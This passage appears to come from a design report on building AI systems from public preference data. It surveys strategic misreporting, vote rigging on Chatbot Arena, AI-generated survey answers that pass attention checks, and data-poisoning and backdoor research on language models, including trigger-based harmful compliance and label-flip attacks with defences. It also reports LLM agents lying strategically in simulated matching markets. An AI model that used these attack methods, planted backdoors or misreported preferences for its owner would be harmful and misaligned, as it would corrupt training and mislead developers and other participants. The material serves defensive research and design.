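A small group succeeds because hardly anyone else's data contain the signal. Write a for the group's share of the data, s for the share of ordinary data that contains the signal, and g for how strongly those ordinary data favour a different label, at most 1. If the firm trains the best possible classifier, the group's success rate is at least

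1 − ((1 − a) / a) · g · s

When g is 1 and the signal appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary resumes, a group with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the signal appears in one of every 100, the formula requires about 9% of the data for the same guarantee.

People who want a chatbot to behave differently on ordinary questions can't rely on a rare signal, because everyone else's reports cover those questions too. But they may face little opposition on a narrow subject. If only 30 of 1,000 participants compare replies about a medical treatment, and ten of them coordinate, those ten supply a third of the evidence on it. The designer should count participants for each subject, because a group with a small share of the whole dataset can still have a large influence on one subject.

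Overall quality scores may not reveal the effects of coordination. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a large music recommender in which a group added one song to some of its playlists. The recommender then suggested that song more often, while recommendations for other users stayed largely the same. A group can also pool its members' data to predict how well a strategy will work, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

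Groups often interfere with one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) explains such results as competition between labels. Each group's data support its own label for a signal, and the group succeeds only if that support outweighs the support for rival labels from other groups and from everyone else. Groups that want the same label for the same signal strengthen each other.

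Sloppy coordination also makes a group less effective. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan (2025) found that members' errors cut the success rate from 100% to just under 60% in some cases. A group twice as large but with four times as much error could do worse than the smaller one.

Members must also have a reason to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, taking part costs c, and outsiders enjoy a share γ of whatever benefit S the group achieves. Joining pays only if

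S > c / (1 − γ)

If joining lowers a person's payoff by 0.05 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join unless the group is large enough to achieve a benefit of 0.25. With a shared chatbot, people who want the same setting benefit fully whether or not they helped, so γ is close to 1 and hardly anyone has a selfish reason to join. Someone who controls 50 fake participants avoids both difficulties, because the fakes follow instructions exactly and don't need persuading.

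### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied target for fake votes is Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard. Researchers at Google and four universities worked with the site's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which used simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes to estimate how many votes a manipulator would need. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Lifting the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took only 381 votes, because models near the bottom had fewer real votes.

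The manipulator has to ask many more questions than the number of votes needed, since the site chooses which two models answer. The 322 votes that lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth required about 18,000 questions. The manipulator also has to recognize the target model from its reply, and simple word counts were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy. Without any defences, the whole attack would cost an estimated $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognizes the model.

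*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient strategy that could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes. In one simulation with about 27,000 new votes, the target model rose 15 places, compared with one place when people voted normally.

Both groups ran their tests offline and told the operators in 2024. In a note in the first study, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and it was adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* named Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many accounts, as a concern. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Anyone can then check the rankings, but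 manipulators can also use the data to plan attacks.

These studies show that a few hundred or a few thousand votes would be enough, but not that anyone has cast them. The lack of known attempts is only weakly reassuring, because a manipulator who votes like an ordinary user on most questions is hard to detect.

### AI-generated survey answers

Schemes that recruit participants through online survey companies face a similar problem at a smaller scale. Sean Westwood's 2025 paper *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes an AI agent that answers surveys. The agent kept up a consistent personal background and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood estimated that 10 to 52 AI-generated responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner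 in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

Those numbers roughly match the square root of the number of people polled. In a close poll of 1,500 people, chance alone typically produces a margin of about 39 votes. If a developer recruits 1,000 people to settle a disputed question about a chatbot, a few dozen fake respondents would probably be enough to change a close result.

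Most people who let an AI fill in a survey probably want the payment and don't care about the result. Their answers can still do harm, because a developer who trains on them would be copying an existing model's views while believing they came from the public.

### Who belongs to the group

When a developer adapts a model to a named group, such as nurses or speakers of Welsh, the decision about who counts as a member becomes part of the aggregation rule. If 20 people answer the survey that supplies the group's context examples, and two of them are outsiders passing as members, those two can shift ten percentage points from one answer to another.

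Even when a group's spokesperson is honest, the group may have chosen that person for strategic reasons. Suppose five groups share a model and the developer averages their spokespeople's ideal points. A group whose members want 0.65 would like its report to be 1, so it might elect someone who sincerely wants 1 and get the benefit of exaggerating through an honest report.

A group can also gain by splitting. If two groups want 0.2 and 0.8 and a scheme averages these values with equal weight, the result is 0.5. If the second group registers as two groups, the result is 0.6. Counting people instead of groups removes this incentive, but then groups gain by overstating their size.

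Even a small faction can benefit from splitting off when the rule serves the worst-off group first. Suppose one group wants a setting of 0.2. In another, 90% of members want 0.3 and 10% want 1. If the rule minimizes the highest average loss of any group, the setting is about 0.29. If the 10% register as a separate group, the setting rises to 0.60, halfway between 0.2 and 1, even though nobody has lied about their preferences. The designer should fix the list of groups before announcing the rule and require a minimum size for any group added later.

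### Remedies and what they cost

Identity checks can range from a confirmed email address to an official document, and each stricter check makes fake accounts harder to create. But people may answer differently once they are no longer anonymous, as the Google study of Chatbot Arena warns, and those with the most to fear from exposure may not take part. Requiring proof of group membership can be worse, since people may have to disclose their religion or an illness. Identity checks also don't stop real people from coordinating or selling their votes.

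Limits on each account's activity work best with identity checks, because a manipulator who can open accounts freely will open more. The Google study suggests basing the limit on the activity of ordinary users, for example at the median, which half of them would reach. The study also considers ignoring questions that someone has already used, so a manipulator would have to prepare a new one each time for about $2.20. At that price, the 18,000 questions behind Claude's one-place rise would cost $39,600 instead of almost nothing.

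Developers can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. In the study's tests, this caught manipulators who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly false scores exposed them but made the leaderboard less accurate. A more serious drawback for a scheme that collects preferences is that the method could also flag a sincere minority, whose votes differ from everyone else's too.

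Random selection limits the influence of real coalitions as well as fake participants. Suppose 50 activists in a population of 100,000 answer an open call that attracts 500 people in total. They make up 10% of the participants. If the developer instead invites 500 people at random and everyone accepts, the expected number of activists is 0.25. Many people decline in practice, but even if only one ordinary person in 20 accepts while every activist does, activists make up only about 1% of the participants. This protection depends on a reliable list of real people, and a list of user accounts may already contain fakes. Random selection also costs more than an open call, and in a sample of 500, chance alone can easily shift a vote share by two percentage points.

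Caps on influence limit the damage from manipulation that the checks miss. A rule that gives replies in proportion to their support is less sensitive than one that always follows the majority. Kim and colleagues note that under standard RLHF, a tiny change in a nearly tied population can switch the model entirely from one reply to the other. If 501 people prefer one reply and 500 the other, two fake participants backing the less popular reply can cause that switch, but under a proportional rule they change each reply's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. The drawback of a proportional rule is that the model sometimes gives replies most people dislike, which a developer can't accept for dangerous requests.

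Differentially private training also caps how much any single record can affect the model, and it adds noise. Battiloro and colleagues cite research that found it can impede coordinated groups, but its formal guarantee weakens as more people act together. This kind of training also makes it harder for a model to learn from small groups with sincere but unusual preferences, who are often the people a developer hoped to serve by adapting the model.

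Because every remedy is imperfect, the designer should calculate how fragile a result is before using it. In voting research, the margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. A designer can similarly calculate how many added reports would change a decision. In the divided group of five, two extra reports would move the median by 0.40. In the group that nearly agrees, even four would raise it only from 0.39 to 0.45. If the number of reports needed to change a decision is smaller than the number of participants with unconfirmed identities, the developer should confirm more identities or recruit a new random sample before training on the result.

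## Estimate how many people will misreport

A rule that rewards lying does little harm if few people lie. In laboratory experiments, the share of people who told a profitable lie ranged from zero to about 60%. The share depended on what participants knew about each other, how hard the profitable lie was to work out, and whether they had seen earlier results.

### When people can watch the effect of exaggerating

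Louis and colleagues tested three rules on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of 80 rounds, the software formed new groups of five and gave every student an ideal point, a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student then reported a number and earned more the closer the group's result came to their ideal point. For a third of the students, the result was the mean of their group's reports. For another third it was the median, and for the rest it was a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports.

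The conditions made strategic play easy. Students knew one another's ideal points, saw one another's reports live, and had a little over 20 seconds to revise their own. The screen also showed what each of them would earn if voting stopped at that moment.

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most reports were at one end of the scale. The group results under these two rules resembled a weighted average, with 77% of the weight on the strong Nash equilibrium and 23% on the result of honest reports. These weights describe group results, so they don't mean that 77% of the students lied. In the earlier example of two members who want 0 and three who want 0.6, the same weights would put the result at about 0.54, compared with 0.6 at the equilibrium and 0.36 under honest reports.

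The students exaggerated for very little money. When the result was the mean of the stated preferences, overstating a preference by 30 points moved the result by 6 points. That was worth 7.5 cents if the round counted toward the student's pay, but only ten of the 80 rounds did, so the expected gain was less than one cent. That was apparently enough when exaggerating carried no penalty and students could see the benefit on the screen.

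The next table shows how far the average report was from the student's ideal point.

| Position in the group | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle member | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Members on either side of the middle | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Outermost members | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| All members | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Trimming made almost no difference overall. Under the median, the middle member reported nearly honestly, and group results were on average 2.3 points from that member's ideal. The outermost members were as inaccurate under the median as under the mean, probably because the exact numbers they reported almost never changed the result.

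The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), also finds that partial trimming doesn't stop people exaggerating. Trimming raised the average payoff but lowered the payoff of the worst-off member. The researchers chose ideal points that should give different results under the three rules, so they left out many groups whose middle member was near the centre of the scale, where the choice of rule would matter less.

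### When the best lie is hard to find

Puppe and Rollmann gave 120 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, the harder problem of dividing 100 units of money among three public projects in groups of five. Half played under the mean and half under the normalized median, which rescales the medians to sum to the budget. For each set of preferences, they played five rounds knowing only their own ideal division and three rounds knowing everyone's.

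Even when participants knew nothing about the others' preferences, the share of honest reports under the mean fell from 21% at first to 2% by the fifth round. Participants saw the group's result after each round, and from that they could work out in which direction to exaggerate. About 36% of all reports under the mean exactly matched the lie that the theory predicts, which usually meant giving all the money to one's favourite project. Puppe and Rollmann note that their findings agree with an earlier experiment by Carla Marchese and Marcello Montefiori on averaging along a single scale.

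One of the four sets of preferences had a less obvious equilibrium, in which two members had to give everything to a project that was not their favourite. Only 11% of reports matched this predicted lie, but 28% were the best response to what the others had done in the previous round. People who can't work out an equilibrium can still improve their position by reacting to the last result.

Under the normalized median, one member of the group could gain by lying under two of the four sets of preferences. In one of them, the member wants 60 units for a project and has to ask for 30 to gain. Nobody found the lie, even in the three rounds with full information.

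Exactly honest reports were about three times as common under the normalized median as under the mean, but they made up only 19% of the total. Average payoffs were 18% higher under the normalized median, or 27% higher when participants knew one another's preferences. With that knowledge, 89% of results under the normalized median and 65% under the mean were Pareto efficient, meaning no other division would have helped someone without hurting anyone else.

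The welfare advantage partly reflects how the experiment paid people. A participant earned 200 units for getting exactly their ideal division but only about 42 if the result differed from it by a total of 20. Such payoffs favour a rule that gives one member exactly what they want over a rule that leaves everyone moderately satisfied. The advantage might be smaller if payoffs fell more gradually.

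### What voters know about the others

Under the Borda count, ranking a rival last can help a worse option win. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested whether people take that risk. Committees of three ranked four options, and one member of each committee knew how much the other two valued every option. If everyone ranked honestly, the informed member's second choice won by one point. The informed member could make their favourite win by ranking that second choice last.

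Informed members who knew only the others' preferences told the winning lie in just 11% of cases with one set of payoffs and 17% with another. When they could also see how the others had voted, they told it in 50% and 52% of the cases in which a lie could succeed.

The cautious members seem to have behaved sensibly. A successful lie raised the informed member's payoff from 9 tokens to 14, but it left the favourite only one point ahead, so an unexpected vote could make the third choice win, worth 3 tokens. If every failed lie had led to the third choice, lying would have had to succeed 55% of the time to match honesty's average payoff. The two uninformed members each voted honestly about 75% of the time, so both were honest about 56% of the time. On these rough assumptions, lying and honesty had about the same average payoff.

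Successful lies were rare, but many of the reports were still false. Of the informed members who couldn't see the votes, 47% falsely ranked their second choice first to protect its lead and avoid something worse. Only about a quarter submitted their true ranking. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn the wrong preferences from members who lied to prevent a worse result, as well as from those who lied to get a better one.

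About a quarter of the uninformed members also submitted false rankings, although they could not know which false ranking might help. To find out whether they were trying to foil an informed rival, Kube and Puppe repeated the experiment with 96 new people and told them that nobody had any information about the others. The rate hardly changed. Some of these people may have felt that they had come to do more than copy out their preferences. Designers should expect some false reports that have no strategic purpose.

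Kube and Puppe suggest treating one half as an upper bound on the rate of manipulation in real elections. That may hold for a single vote, but it is too low for a process that people repeat, because each participant in their experiment played the informed role only once and nobody learned any results until the end.

### Learning from earlier results

Experience made a large difference in an experiment by De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*. Groups of 21 students in Milan reported whole numbers from 0 to 20, and the average was the result. Each student earned more the closer the result came to their assigned position. To earn the most, students with positions above 10 should normally have reported 20, and those with positions below 10 should have reported 0.

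In the first five rounds, students saw no results, and only about a quarter of their reports were at the correct end of the scale. They then kept the same position for five rounds and saw the result of each. The next table shows how the share of reports at the correct end changed among students who didn't know how the others' positions were distributed.

| Five rounds with results and a fixed position | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
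|---|---|---|
| First block | 30% | 51% |
| Second block, with a new position | 39% | 60% |
| Third block, with a new position | 46% | 58% |

The share dropped at the start of each new block because many students had learned what worked from one position without understanding the general rule. For an AI scheme, this suggests people exaggerate most when they answer the same question repeatedly and their views stay the same. Someone who has learned to exaggerate about a chatbot's tone may not immediately exaggerate about its medical advice.

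Another group of students, who knew exactly how the others' positions were distributed, were no more likely to exaggerate overall. When positions are averaged, a single published result is enough to show people which way to exaggerate, so knowing the others' preferences adds little, though it matters more under the Borda count.

Moderates stood to gain most from exaggerating because they had more room on the scale, but they did it least. Students within two places of the centre gave the extreme report 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those within three places of either end (not counting the ends themselves). Reporting 20 instead of 18 may feel more like rounding up than lying. Averaging may therefore leave people with strong views more influence in practice than the equilibrium predicts, because moderates exaggerate less than they could.

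Students who had taken a course in game theory were also more likely to exaggerate. A developer who recruits participants from an online forum for AI enthusiasts might therefore see more exaggeration than one who recruits from the general population.

Among students who knew the others' positions, 44% of reports were at the correct end of the scale and 9% were exactly honest. Nearly half were neither, and included moderate exaggerations and mistakes. A developer who tries to recover the truth by assuming that everyone is either honest or a perfect strategist would misread these reports.

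### False reports under rules that reward honesty

De Sinopoli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 other students, using the median instead of the average. Nobody could gain by lying, but only 20% of reports were exactly honest, close to the 19% that Puppe and Rollmann found under their version of the median. The share of honest reports didn't rise with experience.

Most of the inaccurate reports were harmless. More than 70% of the students' reports were either honest or on the same side of the previous result as the student's position. Exaggerating in that direction usually leaves a median unchanged. Puppe and Rollmann found that members who held the median position on every project, or could benefit from the hidden lie, were more careful. When they knew everyone's preferences, 42% of their reports were honest, compared with 19% for the other members. Some participants who didn't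 know everyone's preferences said they had tried to irritate the others.

A developer can therefore trust the setting that a median produces but should be wary of training a few-shot adapter on the separate answers.

Experiments on assigning pupils to schools show that people often fail to recognize when honesty is best. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, each school provisionally holds its best applicants while rejected pupils apply to their next choice. No pupil can gain by submitting a false ranking of schools. Yet *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports that human participants in earlier experiments submitted their true rankings only about 30% to 70% of the time. Some may have misunderstood or distrusted the rule. A designer who chooses a strategyproof rule should explain in plain language why lying can't help, and use a few practice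 questions to check that participants understand.

### Elections, judging panels and recommendations

People in real elections also vote strategically, but estimates of how many do so depend heavily on what researchers count. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe, 2013) estimates that between 63% and 85% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, meaning that they took into account which candidates could win. But only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voters voted for someone other than their favourite.

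The two estimates differ so much because a strategic voter often has no reason to lie. If your favourite is one of the two leading candidates, the honest vote is also the best one. But when a scheme averages people's ratings, almost everyone can gain by exaggerating. Equally strategic people could therefore cast few false votes in an election and still submit many false ratings, so low rates of insincere voting are poor evidence that people will rate honestly.

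Professional judges may respond to trimming more than the students in Cyprus did. In about 29,000 competition scores given by experts from different countries, the experts favoured their compatriots significantly when every score counted. When panels dropped extreme scores, the favouritism was generally too small to distinguish from chance. A judge whose score stands out may fear for their reputation, whereas the students were anonymous and faced no later consequences. The comparison suggests that people give extreme reports less often when their names are attached.

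Recommender systems offer evidence from a setting closer to AI adaptation. They choose music, videos or posts based on what a user has clicked on or played before, so each click works as a report of the user's preferences. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an online experiment on music recommendations, followed by a survey. Participants, even older ones, adapted their behaviour to what they believed about the algorithm when they expected this to improve their recommendations.

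The experiment compared people who received information about the algorithm with a control group who behaved as they would on their usual music platform. The control group may already have been acting strategically, so the comparison could understate how common such behaviour is. However, the researchers acknowledge that participants may have done what they thought was expected of them, which could have the opposite effect.

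These systems' recommendations are largely personal, so competition with other users can't be the main reason people steer them. A more likely reason is that some actions affect later recommendations too much. Someone who enjoys a children's song with a toddler may skip the next one to avoid getting nursery rhymes for a month. A chatbot that adapts to each user's behaviour could create the same motive. Direct settings would remove some of that motive, because users could state what they want instead of changing their behaviour to signal it.

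People may also try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 US adults about whether they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what the system recommended to them or to other people. The paper presents the survey as preliminary because of its small size. Distinguishing the two motives is still useful to designers, since a user may give false signals to help a cause as well as to get a better personal model.

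### AI agents that report for people

People may increasingly let AI agents answer for them, and an agent may be better than its owner at finding a lie that benefits the owner. Hoshino and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulated markets for jobs, high schools and nursery places. Five agents applied for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran each combination of market, preferences and rule 100 times.

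Under deferred acceptance, the agents submitted their true ranking 95% of the time in the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with an earlier human experiment, in which people did so about 55% of the time. The agents often recognized the rule and mentioned that honesty was the dominant strategy, although the prompt didn't include the rule's name or this fact.

The agents lied much more often under the Boston rule, which makes each acceptance final immediately. Under this rule, a pupil who honestly applies to a popular school first may be rejected and then find that their second choice is already full, so it can be better to apply to the second choice first. The agents found many of these lies, and those who lied often got a place they liked better than the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. This sometimes left other agents worse off.

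The agents did less well with a more complicated variant of deferred acceptance, which cancels applications that displace another applicant without helping the person who made them. This variant can reward lying, but the best lie is hard to work out. The agents were honest 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people, and many of the agents' lies backfired. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought their strategy.

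The agents' honesty also depended on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.2 lied more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described a choice of schools or nurseries, even though the preferences and rules were the same. Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time under another strategyproof rule, in which applicants effectively trade priorities. Designers should therefore test the agents and wording that participants are likely to use.

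No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning mode off, so the results probably understate what current agents can do. Newer agents may avoid many of the failed lies, either by recognizing that honesty is safer or by finding a lie that works. If they knew the rule and could estimate the other reports, they could write a short program to find the lie that Puppe and Rollmann's participants missed.

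A designer therefore can't rely on a complicated rule to prevent misreporting. Such a rule could even favour participants who have capable agents over those who answer for themselves. If the rule is strategyproof, publishing a clear explanation of why honest reporting is best could help both the agents and the people they represent.

### What to assume about first surveys and repeated processes

For a first survey, the designer can assume that complicated lies will be rare if participants answer for themselves and haven't seen any results. Simple exaggeration will be more common. If the scheme averages positions or ratings, it is reasonable to start by assuming that about a quarter of participants will report the end of the scale on their side, and that many others will exaggerate less. If the scheme uses rankings, perhaps one or two in ten people who know the others' preferences will submit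 a false ranking that could get them a better result, and more will give a false ranking for safety or for no clear reason.

If a process repeats the same questions, publishes the results and averages people's answers, the designer should assume that at least half of participants will exaggerate. The result will then probably be closer to the equilibrium than to the honest average. The designer can estimate both in advance from a rough guess at people's ideal points, and should consider a different rule if they are far apart.

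These estimates come mainly from students whom researchers paid to prefer a particular number or option. People with real opinions about an AI system may feel worse about misrepresenting them, or may care enough to try harder to influence the result. The experiments used groups of 3 to 21 people. In a group of thousands, each person has much less influence, so people may be less likely to calculate carefully what to report, but they may still exaggerate when it takes no effort.

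Even when each person answers a survey only once, participants as a group can learn to misreport as they would in a repeated process. If the developer has published the rule and the results of earlier surveys, one participant can work out the best lie and post it online for newcomers to use. For accountability, the developer can publish the rule and the final result but keep running totals private until reporting closes. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, showing people the other votes before they voted made successful lies three to four times as common.

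## Test the trained model with planted reports

Designers can't predict what false reports will do to a trained model just from a good estimate of how many participants will misreport. They can calculate how a lie changes an average or a median, but not how it changes a neural network's answers to questions that weren't in the survey. Security researchers measure such effects by adding poisoned reports, which are training examples planted to push a model toward a chosen behaviour, and counting how many it takes. Designers can use the published counts as a first guess and then run the same kind of test on their own scheme.

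### False ratings from an ordinary user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only ask a chatbot questions and rate its answers up or down. The attacker can't write the answers, but can reward a false one when the model produces it.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, including 200 planted ones that favoured a false claim about a fictional animal. On two-option questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how closely the planted ratings resembled the test question. Chance would give 50%, so at 51% the model had lost its preference for the truth without gaining a clear preference for the falsehood. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a routine quality check would have missed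 the change.

In another experiment, the planted ratings favoured false financial news. A hundred of them had a measurable effect. Even when the training data also contained 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before this training. If each participant supplies 20 ratings, five people could plant a hundred.

The effects were much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them planted, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Computer code was an exception. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted, the model left out a security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does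 than to replace what it knows. A chatbot also already varies its tone, length and caution, so planted ratings about these would probably have effects closer to those on code than to those on the fictional animal.

The training method mattered too. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single ratings. When the researchers switched to direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, but 11% is far below the first method's 51%. One comparison on a small model can't show that DPO is safer in general. Commercial developers may also filter ratings in ways the researchers couldn't test.

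### When the count matters more than the share

A hundred planted ratings among 10,000 could matter because most of the ordinary ratings had nothing to do with financial news and so didn't contradict the planted ones. If training simply averaged all the ratings, a hundred would be too few.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger is called a backdoor. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016%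 of the largest model's training text.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The added examples were harmless instructions, which did not train the model to unlearn the backdoor. The examples of the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger always equaled the planted examples in number.

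The number of fake participants therefore matters most where honest participants report little or nothing. On a question that everyone answers, their share of all participants matters again. For example, if honest reports average 0.39, fake participants who report 1 can raise the average to 0.44 with about 9 fakes added to 100 honest participants, or 893 added to 10,000.

Theory also suggests that changing everything a model does takes more planted data than changing one narrow behaviour. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many added comparisons are enough to force a model into a complete pattern of behaviour chosen by the attacker. This number grows in proportion to the existing data, but it is an upper bound, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of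 the existing dataset, so with enough existing data it falls below zero and sets no minimum.

### When honest reports strengthen planted ones

Honest data can make planted data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. But a copy trained on these lists and 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

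In the planted lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a number sequence always occurred together, so the training data couldn't show which of them went with German. Training tended to link German to the task, which did not appear in the later test questions. The ordinary lists contained the same task without any influence from German, which left the name as the only explanation.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. With p planted examples and h honest ones, the trained model shows this fraction of the planted trait when the trigger is present:

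1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·h))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the honest examples resemble the planted ones. The constant a measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c measures how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 planted examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching honest examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

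The effect requires a trigger that appears only in the planted examples. It also requires enough planted examples, about 500 in the German experiment. The language models had only four and eight billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues also review contrary evidence from an RLHF study, in which planted comparisons failed to create a general backdoor when they made up less than about 5% of the preference data.

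In a scheme that serves several groups, the group's name could act as the trigger. Suppose the developer trains one model on everyone's reports and puts each participant's group in the prompt. If all the planted reports carry the label "nurses", and the honest reports from teachers and drivers show different behaviour, the model may learn the planted behaviour for nurses alone. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, but a model can't adapt to groups without information about which group it is serving. They didn't test preference reports, so this risk is a prediction. It is still a good reason to test planted reports together with the full set of honest ones, and to include the group labels in the test questions.

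### What one flipped answer does to training

For a simplified form of DPO, a designer can calculate the effect of a false answer before training begins. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies models that score each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. At each training step, every comparison pushes the weights toward the features of the chosen reply and away from those of the rejected one.

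Suppose a participant honestly prefers reply A to reply B. Write v for A's features minus B's, s for the probability that the training formula currently gives to A being chosen, and β for a constant that the developer sets. The two possible answers push the weights by these amounts:

- honest answer: β · (1 − s) · v
- flipped answer: −β · s · v

The honest and flipped pushes differ by β · v, whatever the value of s. If s is 0.73, the honest push is 0.27 times β · v and the flipped one is −0.73 times β · v. If s is 0.5, they are 0.5 and −0.5 times β · v. The effects of several flips add up.

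This gives a minimum number of flips for any target. At the attacker's preferred weights, the honest data still push back with a total force G, which the flips must cancel. Each flip contributes at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G / (2β) flips, or 50 if β is 1 and G is 100. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target. If a dataset doesn't meet these conditions, such an attack may or may not exist.

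To find a limit on how far one participant's flips can change the total push, a designer can add up the lengths of β · v over all the comparisons that person answers. A participant who compares nearly identical replies has little influence, much less than one who compares very different replies.

The calculation is only approximate for a language model whose features also change during training, because the effect of a flip changes with them. Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general. Attacks have nevertheless succeeded with few flips. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

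### Defences and their costs

In October 2026, the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, proposed two defences based on this formula in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Both rank comparisons by the length of β · v, then one removes the K most influential comparisons and the other gives them less weight. The ranking doesn't depend on which reply the participant chose, so a liar can't keep a comparison in the data by answering it differently.

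If K is at least the true number of flips, removal guarantees that the average push in training differs from that of the full honest data by at most

B + K · δ / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons, δ is the greatest influence of any comparison that remains, and B is the error from discarding honest answers. If K is too low, the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the developer throws away useful data, and the most influential comparisons are those between very different replies, which may reveal most about what people want.

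The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of them. The table shows how far the resulting model was from one trained on honest data, where zero means no difference. The penalty in the last two rows discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

| Defence | Random flips | Flips of the most influential comparisons | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
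| None | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Remove K comparisons | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Give K comparisons less weight | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Remove K comparisons, with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Removal works very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that the rule removes. Against the targeted attack, removal caught only 42% of the flips and discarded many honest answers, so the result was worse than with no defence. The penalty provided most of the protection against that attack. An older method designed for changes in the population of participants did even better, at 0.103.

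Defences against false reports do harm when people are honest. When nobody lied but the developer still removed 30% of the comparisons, the distance was 0.018. With the penalty alone it was 0.069, more than random flips caused without any defence. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5% of comparisons flipped, every version with the penalty did worse than no defence.

Choosing K is also difficult. When 20% of the comparisons were false, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the model closest to one trained on clean data. That K was large enough for the guarantee in only 15 of 36 cases. A developer who collects reports from the public can't choose K this way, because they have no clean model to compare with.

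They describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. Misreporting could reach that level more easily than attacks could, since in one experiment that averaged students' reports, more than half of the reports ended up at the end of the scale that benefited the students who made them. But people who exaggerate don't flip answers at random, so the first column of the table would be a poor guide to the damage from exaggeration.

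### From attackers to participants

Unlike a saboteur, a strategic participant is affected by all of the model's behavior. Suppose a member's false reports move how readily a chatbot volunteers opinions about films 0.2 closer to what the member wants, but move how readily it volunteers medical opinions 0.3 further away. If the member cares equally about both subjects, the false reports have left them worse off overall, but a poisoning test limited to films would count the reports as a success.

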